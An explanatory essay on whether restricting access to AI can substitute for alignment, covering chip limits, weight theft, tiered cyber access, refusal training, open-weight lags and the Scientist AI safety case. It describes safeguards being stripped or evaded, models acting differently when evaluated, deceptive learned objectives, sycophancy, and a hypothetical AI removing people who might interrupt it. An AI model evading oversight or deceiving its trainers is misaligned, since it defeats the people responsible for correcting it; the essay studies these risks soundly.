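If a tool never causes a catastrophe unprompted, safety depends on keeping it, for as long as the danger lasts, from people who would misuse it (premise 2). Those people can train a dangerous model, steal one, use one through its developer's service, or download one that a developer has published. No single restriction blocks all four routes, so governments and developers combine several.

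### Chips and computing power

Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, and few companies can make the chips for it. A government can therefore limit who trains such models by limiting who buys the chips. The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022.

These limits stop people who would have to train a model from scratch and can't buy or rent the chips. They do little against someone who already has a trained model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card reach the level of the most capable models of the day within a year or less. Limits on data-centre chips don't affect these graphics cards.

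Limits on chips have not stopped well-funded developers either. The Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have all trained models that perform as well as American ones released only months earlier. The gap might be smaller if they had unlimited chips, so the limits may still be slowing them down.

### Guarding the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to train the model themselves. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one or two bytes each, takes up one or two terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. RAND warns that stolen weights would let an attacker exploit all of the developer's investment in data, algorithms and computing power.

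RAND's researchers identified 38 methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study. They estimated how feasible each method would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded states, and defined five levels of security.

Good security can plausibly stop opportunists, but a state that can bribe or threaten employees is much harder to stop. A government that stole a model would have its own reasons to keep it from people who want a massacre, such as a cult, so the theft wouldn't immediately give them access. But there would then be a second copy to guard, and the developer would have no say over its security.

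### Access through the developer's servers

Securing a model's weights does not limit what customers do with the model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described how developers can let people use an AI system remotely, without handing it over, by keeping it on the developer's own servers. Under Shevlane's two conditions, the developer must restrict what people can do with the system and must prevent them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane thought cloud services suited both conditions better than software on users' own machines.

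A developer that keeps a model's weights private can watch for abuse, ban accounts, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026) lists these as powers that a developer permanently gives up by publishing the weights.

Structured access doesn't fully contain a model's abilities, because customers keep its answers and can train another model on them. This is called distillation, and it transfers part of the first model's ability. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says that illicit distillation happens at industrial scale and can reproduce abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic also says its countermeasures had cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. According to a Russian news report, *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за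 рисков кибератак* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries much more about copies with dangerous abilities and no restrictions than about the commercial harm of distillation.

Monitoring also depends on customers accepting it. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and answers from its most powerful models for 30 days to look for attacks. It admitted that the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI continued to offer eligible customers a service that keeps no prompts or answers. In November Anthropic partly gave way, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Business customers can now store the 30 days of records themselves and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the records and alerts both Anthropic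 and the customer if it finds a problem, but only the customer can read the conversation and decide what to do.

That arrangement works well against a rogue employee at an honest bank. It is much weaker if the customer itself is the attacker, although Anthropic at least learns that something is wrong.

### One model, two levels of safeguards

Since June 2026, Anthropic has released its most capable models in pairs. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, are the same underlying model, as TechSpot explains. Fable is the public version and blocks more requests about cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for approved organisations. When the newer Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older, less capable Claude model answers instead.

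Anthropic wrote in June that releasing such abilities to the general public would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. The same request to find a flaw in a program can come from its owner or an attacker, so a safeguard has to be both strong and precise. Pairing Fable with Mythos is a way to work around this problem. Fable gives up precision by blocking most cyber work, including much that is harmless, and Mythos allows that work for customers whom Anthropic has checked.

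In October 2026 Anthropic divided verified customers into three tiers, which it describes in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* gives the conditions for each tier.

| Level | Who can get it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| General release | Anyone | Reviewing one's own code, fixing known flaws |
| Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real |
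| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Simulated attacks on systems that the customer has permission to test |
| Specialized Access | A few organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Tests on systems such as power grids, aircraft and transfers between banks |

Anthropic tested two of the tiers on 50 offensive scenarios with its model Opus 5.5. Defense Access blocked 46 of them at some point. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34. Red Team Access does still block some actions, such as deploying ransomware, but in these scenarios the only restriction was the vetting of customers.

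OpenAI has a similar system. In September 2026 it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical", its highest level of concern, for cybersecurity. At first only a small group of testers could use these abilities in full. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and others who protect critical infrastructure, but the company would not name the organisations.

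The group with access has grown. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue tier, which offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and a Red tier, which offers models that OpenAI has trained specially for cybersecurity. On 5 November, OpenAI gave a limited number of Red customers a new model, GPT-6 Cyber. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI says the model beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, and that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. OpenAI has since offered GPT-6 Cyber to eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service and announced a stronger successor. Anthropic has also widened access by letting business customers outside the verification programme use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans code for flaws.

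OpenAI checks identities and account security, monitors use, and makes customers attest that their work is authorised, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports. These checks should stop most strangers with bad intentions, but they are less likely to stop someone who steals an approved customer's login, or an employee who passes the checks and later decides to misuse the model. Consulting and security firms can also build OpenAI's cyber models into services for their own clients, whom OpenAI may never have vetted. Whoever runs the checks also gains power over everyone else, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes.

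Premise 2 requires access to stay limited to a small group for as long as the danger lasts, but in 2026 both companies widened access within months. Each extension has a sensible justification, because more defenders can find more flaws.

### Refusal is a trained behaviour

OpenAI gives some customers access to less restricted models than others. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95 per cent of requests for advanced cyber work, while the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 1.5 per cent. Much of this difference comes from training. Developers train a model to decline certain requests by rewarding it when it does, then add classifiers, which are separate programs that inspect requests and answers and can block them.

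People have found ways to evade both kinds of safeguard. OpenAI tests for this with a set of requests that try to trick the model into giving forbidden help. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of them and Astra refused 91.5 per cent. That is a large improvement, but about one attempt in twelve still got past Astra, so classifiers and monitoring have to catch those.

Reliable refusal means that a model does what its developer wants even when a user tries hard to make it do something else. Such a model is aligned to its developer rather than to the user. Training a model to behave this way is alignment work, and the familiar difficulty is that behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, and says this makes their behaviour outside evaluations harder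 to predict.

So a defender of the substitution claim who relies on refusal already relies on alignment research. They could instead rely on vetting, guarded weights and classifiers. Classifiers are trained models too, but their job is narrow, and a failing one is more like a bad spam filter than an AI pursuing its own goals. Restricting access therefore depends only partly on alignment research, and training today's models to refuse dangerous requests is much easier than aligning a system more capable than people. Dropping refusal would still be a significant loss, judging by OpenAI's decision to put more work into it when preparing its most dangerous model for release.

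Models for vetted customers refuse few requests, which creates a further need for alignment because they have to be kept in bounds some other way. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* explains that the company trained the model to stay within the scope a researcher sets.

Refusals also annoy honest users. The head of a company that routes requests to different AI models told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because it interrupted them. Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 would interrupt medical and biological questions 85 per cent less often, and in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust. If so, the classifiers have become more precise, but Anthropic would face commercial pressure to block fewer requests even if that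 weakened the safeguards.

Training a model to refuse requests is a weak barrier against someone who has its weights. AISI says such a person can often reverse the training easily, and safeguards hardly impeded its own tests of open-weight models. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber work without refusing.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, for instance by removing texts that would help somebody make a biological weapon. O'Brien and colleagues argue in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that such filtering gives open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge but doesn't remove it. An attacker who strips out the refusals therefore gets much less from a model whose training data was filtered.

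Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the only layer that still offers some protection after a model is stolen or openly released. Someone who has the missing texts can give them to the model to read or retrain it on them, so filtering works best against novices who don't know what to look for. A sufficiently capable model might also work out the missing facts from the ordinary science that remains. Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A model can be a useful biology tutor without having read about enhancing pathogens, but the skill of finding security flaws is hard to separate from that of fixing them.

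Developers can limit a model's skills as well as the facts it knows. When Anthropic trained the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it limited gains in some abilities that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Anthropic says these abilities stayed roughly at the level of Opus 5.5, while related ones such as coding were unaffected. If so, a developer can keep a model generally useful while leaving out part of what makes it dangerous, at least when the two can be separated.

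### How far behind are open-weight models?

All these measures protect one company's model. They all fail once somebody else publishes an equally dangerous one, so a developer's restrictions matter at most until open-weight models catch up.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of four months, compared with three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher than the older model's, the gap grew to six months.

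Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, so the comparison leaves out some of the most advanced ones.

AISI's estimate for hacking is similar. It tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks on networks. One was a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was released in June 2026 and which anyone could download, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that downloadable models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten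 through most of 2025. An attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5.

AISI was careful not to extrapolate, because two closed models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen, and it did not know whether open models would repeat them. Later results suggest that open models were slow to do so. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the US government's testing centre, found K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models. In October, using different tests, Epoch estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness. If so, blocking cyber work has the second benefit of preventing other developers from distilling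 a model's answers to cyber questions.

A lag of half a year is useful for preparing defences, but it is far too short for restricting access to substitute for solving alignment, unless the danger from a given model also passes within that time.

### How long until someone can train their own?

The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models of similar capability reflects decisions by a handful of companies to publish their weights. If every developer agreed to stop publishing, a determined group would have to train its own model, and could wait until that became affordable.

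Let $C$ be the cost of training a dangerous model today, $B$ the group's budget, and $k$ the factor by which the cost of training an equally capable model falls each year. After $t$ years the cost is $C/k^t$. Setting this equal to $B$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln k}$$

A group with ten million dollars could afford a billion-dollar model after about 4.2 years if costs fall threefold a year, or after 2.6 years if they fall sixfold.

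| Cost divided by budget | Delay if k = 3 | Delay if k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 10,000 | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |

Because the formula is logarithmic, even large obstacles add little delay. A chip embargo that made computing ten times as expensive for the group would add 2.1 years at $k = 3$, whether the original wait was two years or eight. The formula also assumes a fixed budget. If the group's budget grew by half each year, the hundredfold gap would close in 3.1 years instead of 4.2.

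Even these delays are probably overestimates. According to Epoch's data, training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 11 times as much computing power as training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released less than six months later. If cost were proportional to computing power, the formula would give a delay of 2.2 years at $k = 3$ and 1.4 years at $k = 6$. Yet K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's training compute speculative, and Moonshot may have tuned its model to the benchmarks. But the formula leaves out the advantages of following other developers. A follower can read published research and avoid expensive dead ends, and it may be able to train its model on the leading model's answers.

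Theft shortens the delay further, because a thief has to break in but doesn't have to train a model. Open release ends the delay for everyone at once. Restrictions therefore delay access only for as long as the fastest route takes, and closing three routes may gain very little if a faster one stays open.

Rare failures also become more likely over a long period. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers hold dangerous weights and each has a 1 per cent chance of a leak each year. The chance of no leaks in twenty years is $0.99^{100}$, or 37 per cent. If the annual chance is 5 per cent, it is 0.6 per cent. One leak need not cause extinction, and most thieves would want money, but no one can undo a leak, so the number of people with access only goes up.

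Premise 2 could still be true if the major governments agreed to stop anyone from training or publishing models above a certain level, and lowered the permitted amount of computing power as methods improved. That would be much stricter than vetting customers and guarding servers, and nothing like it existed in 2026.

### Defending the targets instead

Some critics conclude that limiting access is the wrong approach. The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues for resilience, which means making society better at withstanding misuse from any source. Their opponents favour non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI in few hands.

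Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model usually lacks the information to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email to a stranger may be marketing or an attempt to steal a password, and the text looks the same. The difference lies in what the sender does next, so Narayanan and Kapoor think the best defences belong at that stage, in email filters, browsers and banks. These defences work regardless of which model an attacker uses, or whether they use one at all.

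They also doubt that non-proliferation can last, because too many people know how to build these systems and the cost keeps falling. Trying to enforce it anyway would concentrate AI in a few companies, and if many services rely on the same few models, one flaw can affect all those services. A society that had relied on non-proliferation would be badly prepared when it failed.

The 2026 evidence on open-weight lags supports their doubts about how long restrictions last. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers say the restrictions on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards stripped out. AI has also helped defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that, in a review of 27 software projects by European Union agencies, maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the 88 possible flaws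 they assessed.

Advocates of non-proliferation, such as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, can reply that resilience takes time to build, and restrictions provide that time. AISI likewise describes the open-weight lag as a window in which defenders with the best closed models can act before attackers have the same abilities. Both companies' tiers follow this logic.

Defenders' advantage is also less secure than it looks, even in software. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox before it ships them to users, a delay that defenders had thought tolerable. In October 2026, Epoch's researchers showed that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn those fixes into working attacks before users received them. They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla could shorten the delay or hide the fixes until they ship, so the finding supports faster defence as much as it supports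 limiting access.

The bigger disagreement is about threats with no good defence. Filters and repairs work well against frequent attacks that do limited damage, because defenders learn from each one. They work much less well against a new pathogen, and Bostrom's warning that some weapons may have no affordable protection applies to resilience as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI to become a superhuman system that could devise such weapons on its own. If they are right, few misuses threaten extinction and resilience is a better policy than limiting access. But the claim that limiting access can substitute for alignment assumes that tools will become more capable than people. Under that assumption, their case against limits is weaker, although their doubts about how long limits can last still apply.

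How much a delay helps depends on how fast defenders can build the defence. Four to seven months is plenty of time to repair a browser, but fitting most of the world's buildings with ventilation that removes airborne viruses would take many years. That is longer than any open-weight lag so far and several of the delays in the table.

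## Can an AI that only answers questions cause harm its user did not intend?

Access restrictions determine who can ask a powerful tool questions, but they don't help a well-meaning user who acts on a bad answer. The first premise of the substitution claim is that a tool is dangerous only if its user intends harm, which implies that such answers are never disastrous. Karnofsky defended this premise by arguing that a program which scores options and displays the highest-scoring one has no reason to trick anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that Karnofsky was criticising, replied that this description leaves out the parts of the program where the harm would arise.

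### Four unexplained parts

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argues that Karnofsky takes four components of a "Google Maps AGI" for granted. The program must understand what its user wants, model the world well enough to predict what an action would do, find a good plan, and explain that plan. Yudkowsky calls all four "magical", meaning only that nobody has said how they work.

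The tool AI that Karnofsky sketches finds a plan by checking every possible action. Even Google Maps can't check every route, and a general AI would have vastly more options. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, but researchers needed about thirty years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A general AI would therefore return a good plan rather than the best one, and which good plan it returned would depend partly on the user's wishes and partly on which plans its search could most easily generate.

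A tool's answers are also harder to explain than they might seem. A complete explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. A tool might propose a DNA sequence and report that the resulting protein cures cancer, even though no human could confirm this by following the reasoning. A laboratory could test the protein, but many plans cannot be tested before they are carried out.

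After a dozen such answers, Yudkowsky expects the users to add a requirement that plans be understandable. To satisfy it, the program has to predict how its user would react to each possible report and choose a report on that basis. In the notation used earlier for Karnofsky's tool, it now also computes

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; V\big(g(r, D)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible reports, $g$ predicts what the user will believe and do after reading report $r$, and $V$ scores that result. The report has become an action, and the program chooses it for its effect on a person.

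Yudkowsky adapted an example from Viliam_Bur, a commenter on the exchange. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that he will unavoidably die soon and that this report is 99.999 per cent reliable. It has predicted that this answer will lead him to kill himself. His death would eliminate the disease at no treatment cost and make the report accurate. Nobody meant to harm him, but the program gave an answer that did not serve his aim of being well, and it selected the words for their effect on his behaviour.

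Changing the score $V$ replaces one problem with another. If the program maximises the accuracy of the user's beliefs, a self-fulfilling prophecy scores very well. If it maximises the goodness of the outcome, it may tell the user something false that leads him to do what the program counts as good. If it maximises his happiness, talking him into taking drugs can raise the score. Yudkowsky argued that a programmer who tries to turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into mathematics runs into many of the same problems as one who is building an agent. He did not claim that any particular failure was certain.

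### A report that nobody optimises

Karnofsky replied in the comments that the program need not choose what to report. His example was AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky had said that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its own reward. Karnofsky proposed to compute AIXI's best policy and then "print" it with a fixed algorithm that maximises nothing. Other fixed algorithms would answer questions of the form "What will be its effect on ___?" People would read the output, adjust the program until the policy looked safe and desirable, and carry out that policy by other means.

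This answers the patient example well. A fixed printer doesn't contain the equation for $r^{*}$, so it can't select a report that drives somebody to suicide. Yudkowsky's argument about manipulation applies only to tools that choose explanations based on their effects.

He had two objections to the revised design. AIXI can pursue goals only about its own sensory data, and he knew of no way to give it a goal about the outside world, even a very simple goal in a toy universe. He also doubted that any fixed algorithm could make an alien, superhuman plan clear to people without considering which statements they would understand. Designers may therefore have to choose between a fixed algorithm that reports the plan faithfully but in a form people can't understand, and a program that models its readers in order to explain the plan to them.

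The instruction to keep adjusting until the policy looks safe can also lead people to approve an unsafe one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plan in a hundred is safe, and that reviewers pass every safe plan and catch 95 per cent of the unsafe ones. Out of 10,000 plans they approve 100 safe ones and 495 unsafe ones, so about five in six approved plans are unsafe. If half of the plans had been safe to begin with, about 95 per cent of the approved ones would be safe. Human review helps in both cases, but whether it is enough depends mostly on how often the program produces safe plans, which premise 1 takes for granted. Reviewers also have to fill in the blank themselves, so they can only ask about effects that occur to them.

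Karnofsky's rejoinder shows that someone could build a tool without this flaw. But developers tune most of today's chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which is a crude way of choosing answers by their effect on the reader. One result is sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, treat sycophancy as a present-day case of misalignment and note that sycophantic chatbots can hurt vulnerable people by endorsing their dangerous beliefs or plans. So a system that only answers questions already causes harm that its users did not intend. This harm is very far from extinction, and to cause extinction a tool would need to steer people persistently towards some end.

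### Goals that nobody wrote

A tool could acquire such an end from the way it searches for answers. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes a passage Yudkowsky had written years earlier, which says that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". It has to plan how to acquire knowledge and pick an answer out of an immense number of possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague and pointed out that ordinary software optimises all the time without becoming an agent.

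Bostrom made the worry more specific in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which identified two points at which a powerful search could go wrong. First, it could find a solution that meets the user's stated criterion in a way the user would hate. A user who follows that plan gets the same result as if the AI had carried it out. Second, the search could go wrong while it is still running. A sufficiently sophisticated program plans its own search, deciding what to explore first and how to use its computing power. One plan that would make success more likely begins with obtaining more computers and removing the people who might interrupt.

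The first of these dangers is the stronger point against premise 1, because it requires only a clever search and a user who can't foresee every side effect. For the second, the program's search would have to include actions in the outside world that could improve the search itself, and the program would need some means of taking them. A chess program decides which lines of play to examine first, but its search covers only moves on a board, not ways to get a second computer. A strict tool can act only through its report, so the second danger also depends on the text that the user reads.

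Goals can also arise in training. Training searches for settings of a model's weights that score well, and in some tasks the best-scoring settings may make the model itself search for good options according to some objective. Hubinger and colleagues described this in 2019 as learned optimisation. Because training selects only for performance, the model's objective may differ from its developers', as in goal misgeneralisation. Evolution similarly selected humans for having descendants, but it produced people who want many other things and use contraception. A model with a different objective might even deliberately score well in training so that it can pursue that objective later.

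People disagree about whether a system trained only to predict can cause harm its user did not intend. Commenters on a LessWrong post, *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, argue over whether the best predictor is likely to be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their effects. One objects that the post's examples assume an advanced agent locked in a box and ordered to predict, whereas people actually build predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating. The reply is that the best-fitting model may well be a consequentialist, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

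That reply infers action from prediction too quickly. A good predictor of chess games needs to work out what a strong player would do, so it probably contains a search for winning moves. That doesn't mean the predictor has a goal of making anyone win. But the search would be in the weights, and later tuning may be able to direct it at something else with fairly small changes. Nobody has shown how likely this is in systems much more capable than people.

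A text predictor can also cause harm without having a hidden goal. Suppose a user asks a very capable predictor to continue a document headed "Cure for Alzheimer's disease, published 2045". If the predictor calculates that an AI will probably write such papers by 2045, and that this AI may well be hostile to people, the most faithful continuation is whatever a hostile AI would write. The user would then receive a hostile AI's recipe even though the predictor had worked correctly.

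### Predictions that come true because someone published them

Even a perfectly honest forecast can change the event that it is about. Researchers call this performative prediction.

Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing this year if its customers stay calm. If an AI that everyone trusts publishes a forecast of 20 per cent or more, customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank's chance of failing rises to 99 per cent. These numbers are invented. The last column gives the expected squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0.

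| Published forecast | What customers do | Chance that the bank fails | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Leave their money in | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 50% | Withdraw it | 99% | 0.2500 |
| 99% | Withdraw it | 99% | 0.0099 |

Forecasts of 5 per cent and 99 per cent are both correct if each matches the bank's chance of failure once the forecast is public. The 99 per cent forecast has the smaller expected error because publishing it makes failure nearly certain. If developers publish a system's forecasts, wait for the outcomes and reward accuracy, they are rewarding the system for ruining the bank, even if no one gave it a goal involving banks.

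Some questions have no answer that stays correct once it is published. Suppose a forecast gives the probability that a road will be jammed. If the published figure is 50 per cent or less, drivers don't worry, and the actual probability is 90 per cent. If the figure is higher, they stay away, and the actual probability is 10 per cent. Every possible forecast is then wrong by at least 40 percentage points.

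Route planners and weather services cope with small versions of this problem. The problem becomes serious when one system answers billions of people's questions, and governments act on its answers. Such a system could influence elections, markets and wars through its answers alone.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has the most developed plan for a tool that avoids these mechanisms. In 2025, he and his co-authors proposed Scientist AI, which would pair a model that generates theories to explain data with another that uses the theories to answer questions. Both models would represent their uncertainty. The non-profit LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director, is now trying to build it. *The Scientist AI*, a white paper by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues dated March 2026, describes the design without technical detail. LawZero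 published the formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, in July.

Contextualisation, the first of the design's main ideas, changes the training data. Ordinary language models learn from text that people wrote to persuade, entertain or deceive, and so learn how people pursue goals through language. LawZero wants to relabel the data before training, so that most text becomes a record of which source claimed what, and when. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would count as facts. For example, the false claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth would become the true statement that Ptolemy wrote this. If the internet filled up with pages asserting that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would start to assert it too, whereas a model trained on relabelled data would learn more about the people who write such pages.

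The system then has to infer whether a claim is true. In Wiblin's summary of an interview with Bengio, the question changes from "What would a human say next?" to "What is probably true?" This would also help with the Alzheimer's paper, because the user could ask whether a treatment works instead of asking for the text of a future document. Anthropic has found that models trained on text about undesirable behaviour become more likely to behave that way. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that a system that doesn't learn to imitate its data should not have this problem. However, the safety case sets out what contextualisation has to achieve without supplying a finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues also rule out starting from an existing language model, so LawZero can't adapt one that somebody else has paid to train.

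Consequence invariance is the rule that no training signal may depend on the effects of the system's answers. It excludes reinforcement learning from real-world results and from users' approval. Less obviously, it also excludes releasing several versions of a system and keeping the one that turned out to be most accurate. Developers may later add events after release to the data for a fresh training run, but only as ordinary observations.

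Bengio and colleagues state this rule mathematically. They require the training process to behave the same way under every relabelling of the future that leaves the past and the system's starting beliefs unchanged. In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line, and the published forecast influences the direction. Swapping left and right is one such relabelling, and a predictor that respects this symmetry must treat the two sides as mirror images. It can't pull the marker towards +5 from everywhere on the line, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. It could still pull the marker towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 in place. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the world has and whether the predictor's language can express them. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat, but they do not analyse it.

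To deal with self-fulfilling forecasts, the developers ask the system how likely an event would be if the system published a given forecast. For the bank, it would answer 5 per cent if the published forecast were 5 per cent, and 99 per cent if it were 99. Ordinary, inspectable software then picks a forecast that would remain true once published, or the one that comes closest if none would. Fornasiere and colleagues admit that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem.

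They suggest making the choice blindly, for example by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the forecast nearest 50 per cent, the software will choose correctly for the bank in the table. But suppose a calm bank has a 1 per cent chance of failing and a panicked one has a 90 per cent chance. The software would then publish 90 per cent, because it is nearer to 50, and cause the panic. The safety case instead allows the software to prefer the safer of two true answers according to explicit, audited criteria. That seems better, but it requires someone to define "safer".

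The system has a generator, which proposes hypotheses and chains of reasoning, and an estimator, which assigns probabilities to them. Fornasiere and colleagues require only the estimator to be neutral. If the generator produces a self-serving argument, the estimator should give the weak steps a low probability, much as a mathematician can check a proof from someone she doesn't trust. Requiring the reasoning to be put into words should also make a hidden goal in the estimator easier to detect. Bengio and colleagues concede that this is only a partial solution, since a network may contain beliefs that never appear in any statement.

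### The safety case

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that someone with certain starting beliefs should hold after seeing all the data. For example, if two theories explain the data equally well, and one gives an event a 20 per cent chance while the other gives it 80 per cent, the posterior probability of the event is 50 per cent. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior is consequence-invariant, because it depends only on the data and the starting beliefs, not on the effects an answer might have.

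Real training never quite reaches the ideal, so the main theorem is about imperfect predictors. It assumes a guardrail that uses the predictor's own estimate of how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if that estimate is too high. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers through this guardrail would still raise those odds beyond a set limit, compared with releasing nothing.

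The proof sorts predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss (their total error on the training objective). Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, when the network's weights are random. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. After training, the dangerous share of every band is at most $C \times R$, so whichever bands training ends up in,

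$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start and training multiplies the share by a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million. If training multiplies it by a billion, the theorem allows any probability up to 1.

The inequality is simple algebra, and the system's safety depends on whether $C$ and $R$ are small. For $R$, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine the predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms a hundred users. To allow this, the predictor would have to misjudge about a hundred crucial turns per user, always in the dangerous direction. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all ten thousand is $10^{-20000}$. For $C$, they argue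 that nothing in training favours dangerous predictors, because consequence invariance has removed any signal that points to them.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the safety case, says the chance of a dangerous system is extremely small under clearly stated conditions and concludes that accuracy and safety don't conflict. The safety case is more cautious, arguing that $R$ should be small but conceding that nobody has formally established this for a specific scenario.

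### Where the argument is weakest

The figure of $10^{-20000}$ assumes that the mistakes are independent. Bengio and colleagues call it a heuristic and do not assume independence in the theorem, but the intuition behind it can fail when mistakes share a cause. Suppose that one predictor in a billion contains a learned objective that it serves by understating certain dangers. That one cause produces all ten thousand mistakes, so $R$ is at least one in a billion rather than $10^{-20000}$. Bengio and colleagues reply that even a learned objective must produce a structured pattern of errors, and that such patterns are extremely rare among predictors with a given loss. They are rare among all conceivable lists of answers, but choosing weights at random does not sample evenly from those lists, and neither does training. A short procedure in the weights can generate a very long coordinated pattern.

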